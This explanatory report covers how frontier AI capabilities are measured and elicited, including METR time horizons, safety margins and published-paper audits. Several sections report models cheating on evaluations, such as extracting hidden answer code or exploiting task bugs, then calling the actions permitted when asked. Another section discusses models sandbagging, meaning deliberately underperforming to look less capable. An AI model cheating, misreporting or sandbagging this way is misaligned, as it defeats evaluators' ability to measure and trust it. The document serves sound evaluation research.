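Because uplift is a ratio, it also tends to make novices look more important than experts. If a model raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 4% and experts' from 40% to 50%, uplift is 4 for the novices and 1.25 for the experts, even though the experts gained 10 percentage points and the novices only 3. If people have no chance of success without the model, any chance with it makes the ratio infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats that case as a warning that the model has made a new group of people capable of harm.

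Anthropic has already shifted its focus from novices towards experts. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the corresponding assessment of Mythos 5.1, encourages Anthropic to run more evaluations with people, and notes that the company now concentrates on whether its models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. Another null result from novices would do little to answer that question.

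## Time-horizon scores that cheating and a shortage of long tasks distort

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known estimate of how much skilled work a model can do by itself. Weak scaffolds and small token budgets can make it too low, as they can with any other score. It can be too high if the model cheats, and METR can't determine it if the model solves nearly every task in the test.

### How METR fits a time horizon

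*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Each model attempts every task six times.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the relation as

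ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. METR finds the values of α and β that best fit each model's results. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At an 80% success rate the left side is about 1.39, which gives a horizon of only 26 minutes.

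A model with a two-hour horizon has, on average, about an even chance of completing a two-hour task, but its chance can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are rough. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used an expert's figure instead. METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project, because the people it hires are new to each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the times could instead be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic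 error as large as the usual difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that shifts every horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect the doubling time.

However, the same proportional gain in horizon can reflect different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A scaffold that multiplied a model's horizon by ten might have made a modest or a very large difference, depending on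 where the model started.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) gave three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

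The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

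Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate the model, which may have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it assumes that the remaining attempts are typical, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

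Because there are few long tasks, a small change in their scores can change the estimated time horizon greatly. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A curve like METR's, drawn through those two points, crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If invalid successes raise the 16-hour score to 65%, the curve crosses 50% at about 150 hours. A gain of 20 percentage points at one task length multiplies the horizon by 13, and the new estimate is far longer than any task the model attempted.

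An evaluator who wants a lower bound on GPT-5.6 Sol's capability would normally choose 11.3 hours, since that estimate counts only successes that METR accepted as valid. But METR can reject only the cheating it finds, so even this estimate could be too high.

Better elicitation might reduce cheating. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. If clearer instructions led GPT-5.6 Sol to attempt more tasks honestly, METR would learn whether it could solve them. Other kinds of elicitation could increase cheating, because a model with a larger token budget has more time to find a loophole, and a model with oracle feedback can check whether the loophole worked.

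METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it didn't think the model could fully automate AI research. Both judgments may well be right, but the evidence for them came mainly from outside the test METR had set out to run.

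### Cheating at the AI Security Institute

Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on five models that had each made 475 attempts at hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, the institute counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke a stated rule or took a shortcut outside what the task allowed. All five models cheated without being prompted to. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

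| Model | Cheating rate | Attempts, out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more. If so, evaluators can't assume that cheating raises every model's score by the same amount, and comparisons between models from different developers may be unfair.

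A cheating attempt inflates a benchmark score only if it succeeds, the scorer accepts it and the model would otherwise have failed, so these rates do not show how much cheating would raise the scores. If an evaluator caught none of GPT-5.4's 67 cheating attempts, those attempts would inflate its average success rate by at most 14.1 percentage points, and probably by less. A time horizon could change much more if the cheating occurred on the few longest tasks.

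AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to monitor the attempts may have missed some cheating. When asked, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and sometimes acknowledged an action but presented it as permitted. Their written reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts and 87% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning.

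Evaluators therefore have to check successes as carefully as failures. Failed attempts can show signs of under-elicitation, such as a broken tool or a model running out of tokens, but reading only those would miss the cheating that inflates scores, because the scorer has marked those attempts as correct. METR searches for suspicious attempts by hand and with language models and keywords, then has several people review them before it publishes a time horizon. These checks are part of why an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the attempts could in theory finish in about a day.

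### Running out of long tasks

The main difficulty in measuring Claude Mythos Preview was a shortage of tasks that it could not do. In spring 2026, METR estimated that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the result to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and testers need tasks both shorter and longer than that to measure it. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. The hardest tasks in METR's test take a person about 30 hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, and its estimated horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's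 Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14½ hours to roughly 8 or 20.

A ceiling is easier to see on an ordinary benchmark than in METR's estimate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and their scores have stopped rising. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher without cheating. METR's estimate has no maximum, so it can keep growing after the tasks have stopped providing much information, and the only sign of the problem is the widening interval.

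Better elicitation cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks. Suppose a model solves 95% of a test's tasks with a plain scaffold and 97% with an excellent one. The excellent scaffold might also let the model do month-long projects that it would never finish with the plain one, but a test without such projects can't show that difference. An elicitation gap that seems to have closed may remain on tasks longer than any in the test, much as it did in Palisade's competition, where four agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

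Adding longer tasks to fix the shortage is expensive, because someone has to time people doing them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts, about the usual number per task, would cost $32,000, before bonuses and without counting anyone who gave up. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could spare a month.

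Another set of tests has reached its ceiling even though its tasks are short. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used the tasks from *Think Fast* to measure what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model solved nearly all of them, so the paper could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. *Think Fast* had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

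METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks let the test measure stronger models, but estimated times are less reliable than measured ones. An error in the estimate for a very long task would shift the time horizon of any model strong enough to attempt it.

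### Picking the best of several scores

Luck inflates the highest of several scores, and the effect can be large even without any cheating. Suppose testers run ten scaffolds on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every one of them. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores lies, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The expected best score is therefore 50 + 1.54 × 5, or nearly 58%, although no scaffold is any better than the others.

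The error grows with the number of setups and shrinks with the number of tasks. The table gives the expected best score when every setup has a true success rate of 50%:

| Setups tried | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

These figures assume independent errors. In practice, a lucky choice of tasks would raise all ten scores together, leaving the testers less variation to select from. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of ten scores on 100 tasks falls from 57.7% to 55.4%.

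Measuring the winning scaffold on a separate set of tasks removes this error. The winner may have scored 58% on the first set, but its luck there doesn't affect how it does on the new tasks, so its expected score on them is 50%.

The same procedure works when one scaffold really is better, though the testers won't always choose that scaffold. If the true rate is 60% with one scaffold and 50% with the other nine, the better scaffold will have the highest score after 100 tasks only about two-thirds of the time. The testers' score on the second set would then average about 57%, which is 3 points below the model's true rate with the best scaffold. Using separate tasks gives them an unbiased score for the scaffold they chose, and a larger first set would help them choose the right one.

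METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then runs the model on a larger, separate test set. Palisade, by contrast, improved its hacking agent on the same 85 tasks that produced its reported score. Tuning on the test tasks can inflate a score, and the risk is greater with time horizons than with ordinary percentages, because a little luck on the longest tasks can add many hours. If METR ran several scaffolds on Claude Opus 4.6 and reported only the longest horizon, the result could be much too high even if the scaffolds were equally good.

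### Benchmarks and real work

Even a valid and precise benchmark score may be a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin objected first that METR's tasks are unrealistic. A program can score every task, the model doesn't have to work with anyone else, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it. METR had already described these differences from real work and rated its longer tasks for "messiness". In its original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of those tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made that result its headline.

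Witkin also doubts the scores on the tasks METR did use. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the original test, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. Witkin is much more concerned about the human completion times, because the whole chart depends on them. These times came from small numbers of people, recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which could reward slow work, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly.

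These criticisms of the first version are fair, but some of the evidence is out of date. The 30% figure comes from a March 2025 study, which predates all the models discussed above, and METR has also expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. The possible effect of memorised answers is harder to dismiss, because memorisation would raise scores on some tasks and not others, and a better scaffold wouldn't correct that.

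In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared benchmark forecasts with data from AI companies. Agents doing research work at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent figure was about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

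Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 6 and 9 hours. METR had measured neither; both come from a rule of thumb that relates time horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Part of the gap also arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers rather than specialists, who might finish a task up to ten times as fast, according to estimates Naam reports. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, a three- to fourfold difference remains.

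Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast. OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on those needing four to eight.

If we put these figures into METR's formula, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which is consistent with Naam. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. According to Newsroom America, it doubled about every four months in METR's original chart. Our calculation extrapolates well beyond the only two success rates it uses for each month, so it can't settle the question.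 It does suggest that agents at OpenAI improved quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

An agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, and a single time horizon can't represent both rates.

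METR seems not to have answered Witkin or Naam directly, but it has long accepted much of their argument. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) called the connection between METR's results and real-world impact unclear. On its results page, METR explains that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work, because the horizon describes what a newcomer could do in that time, most of the tasks involve software, and real jobs are messier. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

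METR's latest measurements address the objection more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tests are more like research than a coding exercise with an automatic scorer, but the models may still have been under-elicited. A nearly capable model and a hopeless one could both score zero, and a scaffold that works well for coding may not draw out good judgment.

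Easily checked tasks may also give a misleading picture of how fast models are improving. METR's November report on Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind this estimate measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on those subjects with automatic rewards, so progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

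Critics who think benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness and evaluators who think benchmarks underestimate its capability can both be right. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark, could score 65% with a better scaffold, and succeeds at 30% of comparable tasks in an office. The 50% score understates the model's capability by 15 points, which is the elicitation gap, and overstates its success at work by 20. If testers find the better scaffold but the office can't use it, that overstatement grows to 35 points. If the office can use it, the model's success rate at work may rise too.

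The office figure may itself be too low, because staff may give the agent poor instructions or too little background, as many people did when they asked models for medical advice. Naam's data record what agents achieved with particular companies' tools and habits. They are good evidence of how useful agents currently are to those companies, but they don't show how much a model could do for someone who organised the work around it.

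For misuse, the most relevant test is the one that resembles the attacker's task. Breaking into a computer system is closer to METR's test conditions than most office work, because the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has succeeded and can often try again. An attack is less like a benchmark if it faces an active defender or includes a step that must work the first time. A low success rate on office projects would therefore be weak evidence that a model can't carry out a cyberattack. Similarly, we could infer little about whether a model can run a laboratory from its long time horizon on software tasks.

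## Rules for how much elicitation is enough

Evaluators can't try every way of improving a model's score, so they have to stop and judge how much they may have missed. Several organisations have written rules for this. The most detailed are METR's March 2024 guidelines, which are mainly for testing AI agents.

### METR's procedure

METR wants the final score to reflect what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without evaluators having to make every improvement themselves. They divide the tasks into a development set, on which they improve the agent, and a test set, which provides the score. The procedure has six steps:

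1. Do basic elicitation. Evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, then run it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks whose record is too long for the model to read at once.
2. Sort the failures. Evaluators decide whether each failure on the development set is spurious (easily fixed and unrelated to ability), real (with no obvious fix) or a tradeoff (easily fixed here, but perhaps at a cost on other tasks).
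3. Fix what they can. They remove every spurious failure and make a good-faith attempt at the others, through training or a better scaffold.
4. Score the agent on the test set. If a spurious failure appears there, they fix it and rerun the task, or simply count the attempt as a success. Real failures stand.
5. Allow a safety margin for improvements that somebody might make later.
6. Check the result afterwards. Ideally, another team tries to raise the score, and someone compares the projected performance with what agents go on to achieve.

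The table classifies three of METR's examples.

| Failure | Type | Reason | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of tokens left | Spurious | A reminder in the scaffold or a little fine-tuning would fix it on almost any task | Fix and rerun, or count as a success |
| The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Real | More elicitation might not help | Count as a failure |
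| The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Tradeoff | Telling it to check less would help here but could cause mistakes elsewhere | Count as a failure, unless evaluators chose during development to correct it |

Failing to check an answer and checking it too much are opposite faults, and a reminder that fixes one could cause the other. METR treats a habit as spurious if its errors mostly go in the same direction. An agent that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are has a spurious problem, because one instruction could correct it. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need has a real problem. The distinction is close to that between bias and random error.

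METR's way of classifying failures can be hard to apply. Gemini 1.5 Flash's low score in Project Zero's tests looked like the limit of a small model, but it rose when one added sentence explained the goal. An evaluator who had classified those failures as real would have left them in the score. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups and respond to fixes as it expected.

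### Stopping and scoring

METR's guidelines let evaluators stop improving the agent once they have dealt with every spurious failure and with either all the major types of failure or just the five most important, if new types keep appearing after those.

This rule limits how much work evaluators do but not the size of the elicitation gap, because the number of failures left over depends on how they are spread across causes. Suppose an agent fails 60 development tasks, none of them for spurious reasons. If the five main causes account for 50 failures, evaluators who fix those causes have only 10 failures left. If the five main causes account for 20 and the other 40 failures have many different causes, evaluators may stop with two-thirds of the failures unaddressed.

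How evaluators treat spurious failures also affects the score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 40, and 20 of its 60 failures are spurious. It scores 40% if evaluators leave those failures in and 60% if they count them as successes. If they rerun the 20 tasks and the agent solves half, as it did with the other 80, it scores 50%. Counting the spurious failures as successes is quicker than rerunning the tasks, and reasonable for an upper bound, but it credits the agent with about ten tasks it would have failed.

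METR would rather overestimate a model's capabilities than underestimate them, because a developer may want a low score. If the total falls after evaluators exclude or rerun attempts, METR regards this as evidence that they have gamed the evaluation. Evaluators also can't drop a task as memorised just because the agent did surprisingly well on it. They need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution. These rules make it harder to explain away an alarming result, but also harder to remove invalid successes. METR later began counting detected cheating as failure, which lowers scores.

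Other checks can catch poor elicitation. Low scores on easy tasks suggest a problem with the agent, and erratic scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may suggest one too. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR also suggests, but doesn't require, trying the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, and perhaps on a password-locked one.

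Evaluators must read every test attempt that earned less than full marks and write down why it failed, so that an outsider can review their judgements. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists software bugs and under-elicitation among the problems that a pass rate alone can hide.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a model's measured score and the score the developer would consider dangerous. If the dangerous score is 60% and the margin is 15 points, the developer has to act when a model reaches 45%.

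METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is large enough, but doesn't suggest a figure. Its GPT-4 experiment could not rule out a gain of about 16 points, which would support a margin of that size for similar tasks. That margin would have been far too small for the original InterCode-CTF test, where Palisade's scaffold raised GPT-4o's score by more than 40 points. A margin can cover the gains that remain after competent elicitation, but it can hardly make up for a broken or badly limited test.

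Evaluators also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that a team trying 100 different strategies could find one that produced a large gain within a week. This is a sensible limit on what one team can promise, but the users of a popular model collectively try far more than 100 strategies, so the declaration is weakest for the most widely available models.

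### Checklists from the AI Security Institute and the International Network

The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series introduced a checklist for elicitation experiments in July 2025. The institute tells its researchers to choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also have to fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

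The AI Security Institute's summary doesn't define when a researcher has "exhausted" the possibilities and can stop, and it treats the more creative parts of the work as evolving norms. The institute also lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again, so an evaluation doesn't necessarily end when the researcher stops.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, who often have little money. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets:

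- An exploratory set of two to five questions, for trying things by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20% to 30%, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

This prevents evaluators from mistaking luck for improvement, but it makes their scores less precise. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points if evaluators report a score on all the questions and 10 if they report it on only 25. The Network therefore describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more.

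The document does not cover agents and refers readers to several other documents for those, including a separate METR protocol for evaluating agents and draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft guidance until the end of March 2026.

| Rules | When to stop | What to report | How much effort |
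|---|---|---|---|
| METR | After fixing spurious failures and the major or top five other types | The reason for every imperfect test attempt, warning signs, and a declaration that no easy large gain is known | At least basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold |
| AI Security Institute | No fixed point in the published summary | Positive and negative results in a common format | Fix egregious failures and exhaust useful prompting techniques |
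| International Network | No fixed point | Settings tried and discarded, the reasons for the final choice, and the uncertainty of the score | Enough for the purpose of the evaluation, within its budget |

Without a fixed stopping point, evaluators can stop when the score suits them. A developer hoping to release a model might stop early, while a researcher hoping for a striking result might continue until a high score appears by chance. Preregistration could prevent both. The Network considers it best practice to document and approve experiments before starting work on a model, and evaluators could set the elicitation budget then, though they would still have to decide how large to make it.

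### Matching the attacker's resources

One rule is that evaluators should put in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model. In the formula for C(B), this means the evaluators' budget should be at least as large as the attacker's. The AI Security Institute similarly uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different kinds of attacker could achieve.

Redwood Research judges whether elicitation is enough mainly by comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with those of potential attackers. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model and is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

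The same team could not reproduce what the whole open-source community might achieve, since the community may go on improving a published model for years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results become worrying. Once anyone can download the model, testers have no fixed budget to match and the developer cannot withdraw it.

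In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria to see whether developers promise this kind of testing. One criterion is whether a company gives reasons to believe its elicitation would draw out at least as much capability as potential attackers could, given their resources and methods. For full marks, the policy should include details such as how much computing the company uses for fine-tuning.

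OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, although neither gave quantitative details. Five companies scored zero. Companies were also scored on how they account for improvements made after training, where they can earn credit for a justified safety margin. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues think the margin should allow for the gains that reasoning models can often make from extra computing while they work.

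Few companies planned to monitor outside changes in risk, such as elicitation becoming cheaper for attackers, and ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on this measure. The policies also made little provision for the second team that METR recommends. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on having outsiders repeat the evaluations, and both policies left that decision to the company.

These scores cover written commitments as of 2025, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it promises. But an outsider can't tell whether an evaluation matched a realistic attacker without the details that most of the policies left out.

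### When failed elicitation limits risk

Matching the attacker's effort doesn't help if the model itself holds back during the test. Redwood Research examined two ways a developer might argue that it hasn't. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests instead of refusing dangerous ones. The other is to fine-tune the model on the particular dangerous task. Each argument needs three premises:

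| Prompting a helpful-only model | Fine-tuning for the task |
|---|---|
| The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform | If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks |
| Helpful-only training has removed most of them | The training signal penalises underperformance |
| Those that remain are unlikely | Training removes the behaviour it penalises |

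Prompting takes fewer resources because one helpful-only model works for many tests. It works best against behaviors that also appear in ordinary training. If a model tends to avoid discussing weapons, for example, the developer can include some dangerous requests in training and reward the model for answering them.

Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to seem less capable, is a harder problem. A model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most and behave normally in training. Redwood Research argues that developers could often detect this, because the model's low scores on those tests would look odd beside its other results. If the model sandbagged on many tasks instead, the developer's engineers would probably train it to do better.

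This reasoning assumes that evaluators know roughly what score to expect, but they often don't, particularly for unusual skills such as evading a detector that reads the model's activations. A low score is also only weak evidence of insufficient elicitation, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on some of the AI Security Institute's tasks.

Redwood Research also thought that models at the time probably couldn't sandbag in such a targeted way. That may have been true, but newer models are much more capable, so a developer who relies on this premise needs new evidence for each model.

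Fine-tuning can remove even sandbagging confined to one subject, provided the training covers that subject. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that it is a test task, in which case the training never penalises the sandbagging. This would be unlikely with hundreds of similar tasks, but developers may have only a handful. They may also keep the two sets different on purpose, so that the training doesn't simply teach the dangerous skill, but this makes the training more likely to miss the sandbagging.

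The training signal can be too weak if the model is better at the task than the people who write the demonstrations or grade its answers. The signal was often too weak for the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained on a mediocre model's answers.

The evidence is also mixed on whether training removes what it penalises. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all the hidden performance in Le and colleagues' password-locked models, but little of it in their circuit-broken ones. A developer therefore can't assume that training will remove sandbagging, although these locks were artificial and don't show how a model that had learned to sandbag by itself would respond.

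During reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that people could point out promising strategies and check that the model follows them properly.

When a developer has many relevant training tasks and can score them reliably, fine-tuning provides a stronger argument than the claim that a model is unlikely to sandbag. The developer can also test fine-tuning on models with known hidden abilities, while the claim about sandbagging is much harder to test. With either argument, failure to elicit a capability is evidence of limited risk only as far as the premises hold for that model and task. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

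### What repeated failures can show

Even with a perfect elicitation method, a limited number of attempts leaves some doubt. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A model with that success rate would still fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time. For larger numbers of attempts, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of attempts.

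An attacker who can try many times could exploit even a low success rate. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts if the true success rate is the highest one consistent with the observed failures.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |
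| 30 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 77.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Thirty failures are therefore weak evidence of safety if an attacker can make 50 attempts and tell which one worked. They are better evidence if the attack must succeed the first time.

The calculation covers only one task and one setup. If the scaffold cuts off the model's instructions, a thousand failures show only that the model rarely succeeds with that scaffold, and it might succeed at once with a better one. Evaluators also can't count 30 failed elicitation methods as 30 attempts in the formula, because they didn't choose those methods at random from everything an attacker might try, and methods from one team are likely to share weaknesses.

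### What published papers report

Most published evaluations don't report enough for readers to check whether they followed rules like these. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor that first appeared in May 2026, covers papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor began with 112,303 records and used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that tested a language model on a practical task. The figures below come from their September 2026 revision.

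In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of testing. For the others, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median gap was 3.52 points. So researchers tended to test models behind the frontier, but the gap may be much smaller than the headline figure.

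Testing an old model is also different from under-eliciting it. A paper might measure everything GPT-4 could do and still reveal little about the newest models. Readers go wrong when they take the result as a limit on AI in general, and this is easier to do because the conclusions in an estimated 52.5% of abstracts were about AI as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference.

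The figures on reporting are more directly relevant to elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers and checked whether each one reported the settings that applied to its model:

| Setting | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

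The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. The table shows that readers usually can't tell whether researchers under-elicited a model. Some researchers may have used tools without mentioning them, so the table can't be used to count under-elicited models.

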